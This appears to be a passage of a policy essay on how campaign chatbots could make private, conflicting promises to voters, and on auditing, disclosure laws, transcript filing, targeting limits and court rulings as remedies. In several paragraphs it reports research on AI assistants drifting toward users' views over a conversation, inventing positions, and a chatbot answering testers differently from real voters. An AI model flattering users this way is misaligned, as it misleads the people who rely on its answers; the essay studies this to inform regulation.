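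In a smaller comparison, it still did much better than the alternatives, finding 68% of the useful web pages that any of three tools had turned up, against 15% for a Google search and 2% for GPT-4o with web search. It also alerted the fact-checkers to a little-reported court ruling on private school fees, which led them to update their page on that pledge. Full Fact also uses a language model to write questions that help explain each pledge, according to JournalismAI's *Full Fact*.

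A Greek system described in *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) compares ministers' promises with the text of the laws they pass and labels each promise fulfilled, deferred or contradicted. "Deferred" covers laws that leave the details to later government orders, which may never come. Hadley could nominally keep her promise of a cap in the same way, with a bylaw that leaves its level to a future committee.

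All these tools start with a public promise. If auditors added the commitments they extracted from chatbot conversations, the same software could check Hadley's private promises.

### Cheap reading and scarce access

Language models have made it cheap to write a different message for every voter, and arguably just as cheap to read all those messages. *Measuring Negative Campaigning across Languages with Large Language Models* (2025) used a model to look for attacks on opponents in 18 million tweets from politicians in 19 countries, and the model did better than human coders on one set of test messages. A local newspaper could afford to have a model read all 3,000 conversations that Hadley's chatbot might hold.

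But those tweets were public. The newspaper would first have to obtain the conversations, and being able to read them more cheaply doesn't help with that. Test conversations are the easiest to get if the chatbot is on an open website, as the Sewards avatar is. If Hadley's chatbot answers only the numbers it has texted, auditors need help from people on her list. Each number gives only one clean conversation, because the chatbot may remember it in later ones.

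Consent is simplest when voters donate their own conversations, although they may have named neighbours or a landlord who haven't consented. Chatbot logs contain what thousands of people said about their money, health or housing without expecting a stranger to read it. An auditor could reduce the intrusion by collecting mainly the chatbot's side of each conversation, which contains the promises. The auditor would sometimes need the voter's side too, because a reply like "Yes, exactly" can't be understood without the question.

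Test personas don't expose any real voter's private information, but they deceive the campaign. Six hundred invented tenants and landlords would also mislead Hadley about what the city's residents care about. Morosini and colleagues limited the effect of their fake accounts by never posting from them, but someone who has to question a chatbot can't stay silent.

A vendor's terms of service may forbid automated questions. Morosini and colleagues had a law clinic check their methods, and they cite Sandvig v. Barr, in which a federal judge found that American researchers who break a website's terms in order to test it are not, for that alone, committing a crime under the main US anti-hacking law. The ruling does not stop a company from blocking researchers, as Facebook did to researchers at New York University.

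A campaign could also try to recognise testers. Hadley's staff could tell the chatbot to give only published positions to any number that isn't on the voter file. Even without that instruction, they might notice the test, because 600 extra conversations on top of 3,000 real ones would be a sixth of the total, all about the same few questions. Auditors can vary the wording and spread the tests over several weeks. They can also compare their results with donated conversations. If real landlords hear "no cap" and test landlords never do, that is evidence that the chatbot treats testers differently.

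Even an honest campaign may improve its chatbot for known testers. Sewards wrote in PoliticsHome that he sent his avatar to journalists first because he knew they would try to break it. This is sensible, but auditors can learn little from a launch-day test about the version voters use two months later. Timoneda found that one release of xAI's Grok moved towards both liberal and conservative users on abortion, while a later release moved only towards conservatives.

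Conversations that shift gradually are probably the hardest to test. Timoneda also scored how the assistants replied while users were still explaining their views on abortion. After the first statement, DeepSeek's replies leaned only slightly towards the user. By the fourth, their scores averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal ones, though no user had yet asked a question. He cites research by Nogueira and colleagues in which sustained argument produced two to three times as much sycophancy as a direct question. Hadley's chatbot might give a landlord the published answer at first and offer him an exemption only after he has complained about his mortgage for ten minutes. To catch that, an auditor needs personas that argue back, and she can try only a few of the ways a real landlord might argue.

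## Which disclosure rules and targeting limits would help

If the law required Hadley to disclose what her chatbot tells landlords, auditors would not have to pose as landlords to find out. Most disclosure rules that lawmakers have passed or proposed require only a label on the message, showing that AI made it, who paid for it or why this person received it.

### Whether people notice labels

In *Effectiveness of Online Political Ad Disclosure Labels*, Dobber, Kruikemeier and colleagues (2021) showed 2,424 people a Dutch trade union's video about raising the minimum wage, usually with one of 17 labels. Many of the text labels appeared in large white letters on a black background for ten seconds, yet most people missed most of them. More people noticed a dial that showed how narrowly the ad was targeted and two labels modelled on EU and Irish proposals, which held so much information that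 they filled two screens. People also tended to notice a traffic light that rated the ad's accuracy, and a red or orange light made the ad less credible. But someone has to check the facts before a traffic light can rate an ad, and nobody can check before the election whether Hadley will cap rents.

In *Shielding citizens?* (2024), the same researchers reported on 1,331 people who had seen the video with one of nine labels or with none. Only about 30% remembered a label. Two labels made people more aware that the video was trying to influence them. One stated only that the union had paid for the ad, and the other added that the viewer was shown it because of their income, age and gender. The gains were 0.40 and 0.33 points on a seven-point scale. No label had a detectable effect on opinions of the minimum wage. The samples in the two reports probably overlap, so the reports are better treated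 as one piece of evidence.

A notice in a text message should be harder to miss than a label in a video, because it is part of what the voter reads. In a video, the campaign can make the label very faint. In early 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee released an ad in which an AI-generated James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, reads his own old social media posts aloud. Deseret News reported that the ad had no disclosure. KEYT reported that what appears to be the same ad showed the words "AI GENERATED" in a corner for more than a minute in small, faint text, so the Deseret News reporter may have missed the label.

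### Whether labels weaken a message

An AI label may not change how people respond to a message, even if they notice and believe it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an argument that GPT-4o had written for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. The arguments raised support by 9.74 points on average. Readers who got the AI label were just as persuaded as those who got no label, although 94.6% of them believed it. The label is unlikely to have reduced the argument's effect by more than about 1.7 points, which is less than a fifth of that effect.

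Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested a warning about targeting in three studies with 1,767 people in total, reported in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*. Participants rated real political ads from Facebook, some of which matched their personality. Before some of the matching ads, a pop-up warned that the style seemed tailored to appeal to them. Participants rated the matching ads as more persuasive than the others, with or without the pop-up.

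The warning removed about 12%, 22% and 37% of the matching ads' advantage in the three studies, and only the last reduction was statistically significant. Carrella and colleagues call all three reductions practically equivalent to zero, a label they apply to any effect smaller than 0.126 points on a five-point scale. The advantage was only 0.15 to 0.22 points, so a warning could remove more than half of it and still count as having practically no effect. The studies show that a warning leaves some of the advantage in place. However, they relied on people's ratings of the ads, and researchers disagree about how well such ratings predict whether an ad changes minds.

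Labels can also reduce trust in accurate messages. The Debrief describes an experiment in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible. If political texts work the same way, an honest candidate would lose more from a label than a dishonest one.

All of these experiments tested labels on arguments or ads. A label may matter more on a promise, because a promise depends on the person who has to keep it, while an argument for paying athletes is equally good whoever wrote it. A landlord who learns that software wrote "no cap" has a reason to ask whether Hadley knows about the promise.

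### Notice that one is talking to a bot

Javaid reported that campaigns in California and North Dakota must tell people in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant, but the laws are narrower than that.

The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1167* (2025), which passed with no votes against, requires a disclaimer on political messages that use AI "to visually or audibly impersonate a human". It exempts content that uses AI solely to generate text. A phone call from an AI with a human-sounding voice would need the disclaimer, but a chatbot that only sends texts apparently would not.

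According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), California's 2018 law bans using a bot online to influence a vote if the user intends to mislead people about whether it is a bot in order to deceive them about the message's content. "Online" covers public-facing websites and apps, but it is unclear whether that includes ordinary text messages. The law also protects anyone who discloses the bot, so Hadley's chatbot could introduce itself as a bot and then promise renters a cap and landlords no cap without breaking the law.

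AB 410 would have gone further by requiring every bot to identify itself before any interaction and to answer truthfully if asked whether it is human. The bill stalled in committee in August 2025, according to the status note on the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025).

New Jersey's proposed bill A4729 fits campaign chatbots best. It would require a clear notice before a chatbot tells voters about an election or a candidate's policy positions, according to the law firm O'Toole Scrivo's *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations* (2026). It would apply to candidates for offices as local as a school board, with penalties of $6,000 for a first offence and $12,000 for each later one. The bill has been in committee since May, according to LegiList's *A 4729* (2026).

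| Rule | What triggers it | Does it reach a chatbot that only texts? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota HB 1167 | AI imitates a person's looks or voice | Apparently not | In force since August 2025 |
| California's 2018 law | Someone hides a bot in order to deceive voters | Unclear | In force |
| California AB 410 | Any interaction with a bot | Unclear | Stalled |
| New Jersey A4729 | A chatbot gives election information or a candidate's positions | Yes | In committee |

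Most other states' laws don't mention conversation. About 29 states restrict AI in campaign material, but according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, most of these laws apply only to ads that show a candidate doing or saying something that never happened. Many apply only in the 60 or 90 days before an election. Shapanka points out in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that there are no federal rules on AI in elections. The Federal Communications Commission proposed disclaimers on AI-generated texts and calls, but the AAPC, the political consultants' trade association, objected that a disclaimer could put voters off before they read the message and that small campaigns would struggle with the added costs.

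Most of what is known about compliance in 2026 comes from the vendors. Andrew Missey of Convos told Campaigns & Elections that his company encourages its clients to disclose the AI in the first text, which suggests that each client decides for itself. A rule requiring this disclosure would be the easiest in this section to enforce, because an inspector who receives the first text can see whether it includes the notice.

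### What a truthful label leaves out

Suppose mayoral candidate Carol Hadley follows every proposed labelling rule. A renter receives the text "I'm Carol Hadley's AI assistant. Paid for by Hadley for Mayor. You got this because you rent your home. Carol will cap rents." All of it is accurate. The landlord's text has an equally accurate label but ends with a false promise, "Carol will not cap rents." Neither of them learns from the labels what the other was promised.

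The line about renting comes closest to helping, because a renter could infer from it that homeowners may be hearing something else. But the renter still has nowhere to look up what homeowners were told. A more useful label would link to a page with everything the campaign has told other groups, though most of the benefit would then come from the page rather than the label.

### Publishing every version of an ad

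Titova's model supports publishing all campaign ads, and the Honest Ads Act would have required large platforms to keep a copy of each. For ads that software assembles from interchangeable parts, platforms would have to keep every combination that users saw, along with the number of viewers and a rough description of them. A reporter could then see that tenants got one line and owners got another.

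This would repair the second link in the chain, because other people would see the promise. It would help with the third only if somebody read the archive before the vote. A campaign might try to hide its two conflicting ads among 10,000 harmless variants, but this works less well now that a language model can process them all for a few dollars.

Hadley could avoid the rule more easily by sending the promise in a text message instead of an ad. Platforms could also stop selling political ads, as Meta and Google did in the EU and Washington State. That would leave no ads to publish and give candidates fewer ways to campaign. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by requiring ad buyers, such as Hadley's staff, to upload each ad to the city's election office. But her staff may not know which versions the software created, so the platform would at least have to tell them.

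### Filing what the chatbot said

Canada already has a record-keeping rule for campaign phone calls. During its 2011 election, automated calls sent voters in the Ontario city of Guelph to the wrong polling station. Parliament responded by creating a registry of everyone who phones voters during a federal campaign. Callers must also keep their scripts, and recordings of automated calls, for three years. Investigators can use these records to find out what a campaign said, though nobody else sees the scripts before the vote.

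A chatbot has no script, so the nearest equivalent is its written instructions. Filing these would cost almost nothing and reveal nothing private about voters. The filing would show any order to tell landlords there will be no rent cap. But if the chatbot invents an exemption for small landlords, or starts telling voters what they want to hear, its instructions may still look harmless. A candidate could also tell it to be "warm and flexible" and leave the rest to the model.

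Transcripts would show what voters heard, whatever the cause. Tom Carroll of Convos thinks campaigns should keep records that their own staff can review. The law could also give an election official access to those records.

The official would need to know that the campaign had not edited the file. Hadley's vendor could help by using a standard technique. Each night, it would run the day's conversations through a program that turns them into a short string of characters, and publish only the string. The string reveals nothing about the conversations, but changing a single word in them later would produce a different string.

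That doesn't stop the vendor from leaving a conversation out before computing the string. Letting voters check whether their own conversation is in the file could catch this. If one voter in a hundred checked and Hadley had left out 100 conversations, there would be a 63% chance that at least one voter found theirs missing. With 300 missing conversations, the chance would be 95%.

The timing of the official's review matters as much as the file's contents. Satisfied voters don't complain, so if she opens the file only after a complaint, contradictions between private promises may stay hidden until after election day. Reading a random sample every week would let her publish the promises she finds in time for voters to use them. The main drawbacks are the time this takes her and the loss of voters' privacy. Hadley could avoid the rule by leaving the conversations to an outside group, unless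 the rule covered such groups too.

### Confining the chatbot to a public list

Another approach is to limit what the chatbot may promise. Hadley would publish a numbered list of commitments, and her chatbot could explain them in any tone and order but add nothing to them. Carroll similarly advises that chatbots should not invent positions.

A campaign can tailor its messages to individual voters while drawing on a short list of proposals. According to Government Technology, a congressional candidate named Kloiber sent tens of thousands of Democratic voters letters that an AI app had tailored to each reader's work, neighbourhood and voting history. Every letter led to one of a handful of bills he planned to file if he won. Two neighbours might get letters about different bills, but that reflects a choice of issue, and Kloiber could still file them all.

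In a conversation, a second program would have to check each reply before the voter saw it. If the reply contained a commitment not on the list, the program would replace it with something like "Carol hasn't taken a position on that." In the earlier example, 25,000 conversations produced 125 answers that reversed Hadley's position. A check that caught 90% of them would miss about a dozen. If it also wrongly blocked 2% of the correct answers, roughly 500 voters would be told that Hadley had no position when she did.

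This remedy would repair more of the chain than any label would. The promises would be specific and public, and anyone could compare a screenshot with the list. The chatbot could still be selective, dwelling on building permits and mentioning the cap in half a sentence, much as the senators did with their votes in their tailored letters. A candidate could also fill the list with vague entries such as "fair rents for all", which a chatbot could then explain differently to each side.

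### Letting opponents reach the same audience

American broadcasting law has long required a station that sells airtime to one candidate to offer rivals the same opportunity. An equivalent rule for private messages would let Hadley's opponent send his own message to the people she had contacted. The platform or texting firm could deliver it without giving him their names.

If the rent cap is in Hadley's published programme, this could work well, because her opponent could send the landlords the relevant page without knowing what the chatbot told them. The models offer some support for this. Titova found that private messages stop helping a candidate once both sides can use them equally well, and Bizzotto and Solow found that attack ads reduce wasteful promises.

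The remedy is much weaker when neither promise is public, because the opponent has nothing to send. It also doubles the number of political texts, which voters already resent. A candidate with little money could not afford to use it. Voters may also doubt an accurate warning only because it comes from a rival.

### Limits on data and audience size

Other proposals would limit how finely campaigns can divide voters. In 2019 Ellen Weintraub, then chair of the US Federal Election Commission, suggested that online political ads should target areas no smaller than one political level below the contest, such as counties in a statewide race. A 2020 bill from Representative Anna Eshoo would have allowed platforms to target political ads only by broad location. Hadley could still have advertised by neighbourhood, but most neighbourhoods contain both renters and landlords, so each group would have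 seen the other's ad.

A minimum audience size would help by making leaks more likely. At the leak rate assumed earlier, if each of two opposite promises went to 5,000 people instead of 1,000, the chance that both leak would rise from 15% to 84%. The minimum would have to apply to the people who actually see an ad, because a campaign could otherwise target the whole city and let the software show the ad to landlords. A minimum of 5,000 would also ban all advertising in a ward with 4,000 voters.

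Neither minimum audience sizes nor data limits suit chatbots. A minimum audience size would ban chatbot conversations outright, because each has an audience of one. Data limits would have little effect, because a chatbot can ask voters for the information. It could meet even the EU's rule, which requires voters to supply the data and consent to its use, by asking "Do you rent or own, and may we use your answer?"

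These limits can also make advertising more expensive for small parties with a narrow audience. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues point out that small and new parties that cannot afford television can afford social media, and that a farmers' party saves money by leaving out city dwellers. Suppose such a party wants to show an ad once to each of 50,000 farming households in a country of two million households, at 5 cents a view. It pays $2,500 if it can target only those households, $20,000 if it can choose only rural districts with 400,000 households, and $100,000 if it has to advertise to everyone. A large party that wants to reach the whole country pays $100,000 with or without the limits.

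Losing targeted ads can hurt voters too, because these ads reach people who avoid the news but use social media for entertainment. Meta and Google have stopped selling political ads in the EU, so a small party cannot buy even untargeted ones from them. Established parties with television coverage probably suffer less. The EU's rules protect people's privacy by shielding them from ads based on political opinions they never chose to share, but the rules do not require a party to tell everyone the same thing.

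A complete ban on targeting might not make every campaign more honest, since in the laboratory election by van Gils and colleagues it made some senders less honest with their own voters. A New Jersey bill, S3702, would instead prohibit any AI-generated communication meant to influence an election in the 90 days before it, according to LegiPlex. That would stop Hadley from using her chatbot in the weeks when most voters have questions, even if it only repeated her published programme.

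### Why voters cannot sue over a broken promise

The landlord probably couldn't enforce Hadley's promise in court, even though he has it in writing. In 2003 Dalton McGuinty, campaigning to become premier of Ontario, signed a pledge from the Canadian Taxpayers Federation not to raise taxes without the voters' consent. After he won, his government introduced a health premium. The federation sued and lost, because the court did not accept that a campaign pledge was a binding contract.

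American courts don't enforce campaign promises either. A contract normally requires each side to give something in exchange, but a voter has only a vote to give, and selling a vote is a crime. Courts are also reluctant to let a candidate sign away decisions that she should make in the public interest once in office. And if judges ordered Hadley to keep both of her promises, she could obey one order only by defying the other.

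### Free speech

The US Supreme Court considered a related question in Brown v. Hartlage (1982). Carl Brown, a candidate for county commissioner in Kentucky, had promised at a press conference to take a lower salary if he won. He withdrew the promise when he learned that it might break a state law against buying votes. He won, but a state court declared the election void. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, holding that states may ban bribery but that the First Amendment protects a promise about how a candidate would act in office, even if voters would benefit financially.

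One of the Court's reasons was that Brown had made his promise openly, where his opponent could criticise it and voters could examine it. Hadley's private promise to landlords lacks that safeguard, which gives lawmakers an argument for requiring disclosure but not much of one for punishing the promise. The Court also noted that nobody had shown Brown to be knowingly dishonest, so there is some doubt about whether the decision would protect a candidate who never meant what she said.

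Later rulings have made it hard to punish political lies. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals, and in 2014 a federal appeals court struck down Minnesota's ban on knowingly false statements about ballot questions. The same appeals court covers North Dakota, which may be a problem for another of the state's 2025 laws. That law extends a ban on false information in political ads to text messages and phone calls, according to State and Federal Communications' *North Dakota Legislature Adjourns Sine Die* (2025). Such a ban might not cover Hadley anyway, because "I will not cap rents" is not clearly false until she caps them.

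Disclosure rules fare better in court. In Citizens United (2010), the Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold requirements to name the sponsors of election ads and report election spending, even though it lifted limits on corporate spending in the same case. A short notice that a voter is talking to a bot would probably survive a court challenge too, but a label that overwhelms the message may not. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on deceptive AI election content, partly because its required label could fill the whole screen of a satirical video.

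In Washington Post v. McManus (2019), an appeals court objected to a Maryland law mainly because it placed duties on the websites that carried political ads, although they had no stake in the election. The court thought this gave the websites a reason to refuse political ads, and Google had stopped selling them in Maryland. The judges limited their decision to the newspapers that had sued and did not rule on companies like Facebook. A publication rule that made Hadley's campaign file its own messages would avoid that objection.

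A disclosure rule would face other legal objections. In 2003 a different appeals court prevented the Federal Election Commission from publishing internal strategy documents it had collected from unions and the Democratic Party. Hadley could argue that her chatbot's instructions are strategy too. That argument is weaker for the chatbot's replies, since she has already sent those to voters.

Remedies that control speech face the greatest legal risk. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised, and courts might also strike down a law giving an opponent the right to text Hadley's audience. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using data about doctors' prescriptions in their marketing, which suggests that limits on the data campaigns may use would also be vulnerable. A law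 that confined every campaign chatbot to a fixed list would restrict political speech directly. A city could more safely make the list a condition of public campaign money, much as some places require candidates who take such money to join a debate.

### Voters' privacy

Publishing full transcripts would reveal what voters told the chatbot about their debts, health and landlords. Removing names would not be enough, because a reply such as "Yes, the cap would cover the flat above the bakery on Mill Street" still identifies the tenant. People who expected publication might also stop asking questions and so lose the chatbot's main benefit.

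Privacy law protects voters unevenly. EU law treats political opinions as especially sensitive, so a public file of conversations would be very hard to justify there. California's main consumer privacy law applies to for-profit businesses, not campaigns. A filing rule would therefore need its own protections. The official could read a sample in confidence and publish only the commitments, in general terms, with the number of times each appeared. For example, the entry "The cap excludes owners of one flat: 140 conversations" would give renters all the information they need without identifying anyone.

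### Which link each remedy repairs

The table follows the four steps from a promise to a vote. In the "Voters respond" column, "indirectly" means that voters can respond only because the remedy gives them something to respond to, though no disclosure rule can make them care.

| Remedy | A clear promise | Others see it | Someone can compare it | Voters respond | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
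| "Made with AI" label or bot notice | No | No | No | Barely, in experiments | Faint or late label |
| "Paid for by" line | No | No | Slightly, by linking ads to one sponsor | Barely, in experiments | Outside group with a vague name |
| "You were targeted because" label | No | No | Slightly, as a hint to look further | Barely, in experiments | Vague reason |
| Publishing every ad version | No | Yes, for ads | Yes, if someone reads them in time | Indirectly | Texts and chatbots |
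| Filing chatbot instructions | No | Partly | Only for deliberate contradictions | Indirectly | Harmless-looking instructions |
| Filing transcripts, with published commitments | No | Yes | Yes, if the official reads them before the vote | Indirectly | Outside group |
| Confining the chatbot to a public list | Yes | Yes | Yes | Indirectly | Vague entries |
| Letting opponents reach the same audience | No | No | Yes, if one promise is already public | Indirectly | Keeping both promises private |
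| Minimum audience for ads | No | More likely, through leaks | More likely | Indirectly | Chatbots |
| Limits on targeting data | No | More likely, through mixed audiences | More likely | Indirectly | Asking voters directly |
| Ban on AI messages | No | No | No | No | Human texters with scripts |
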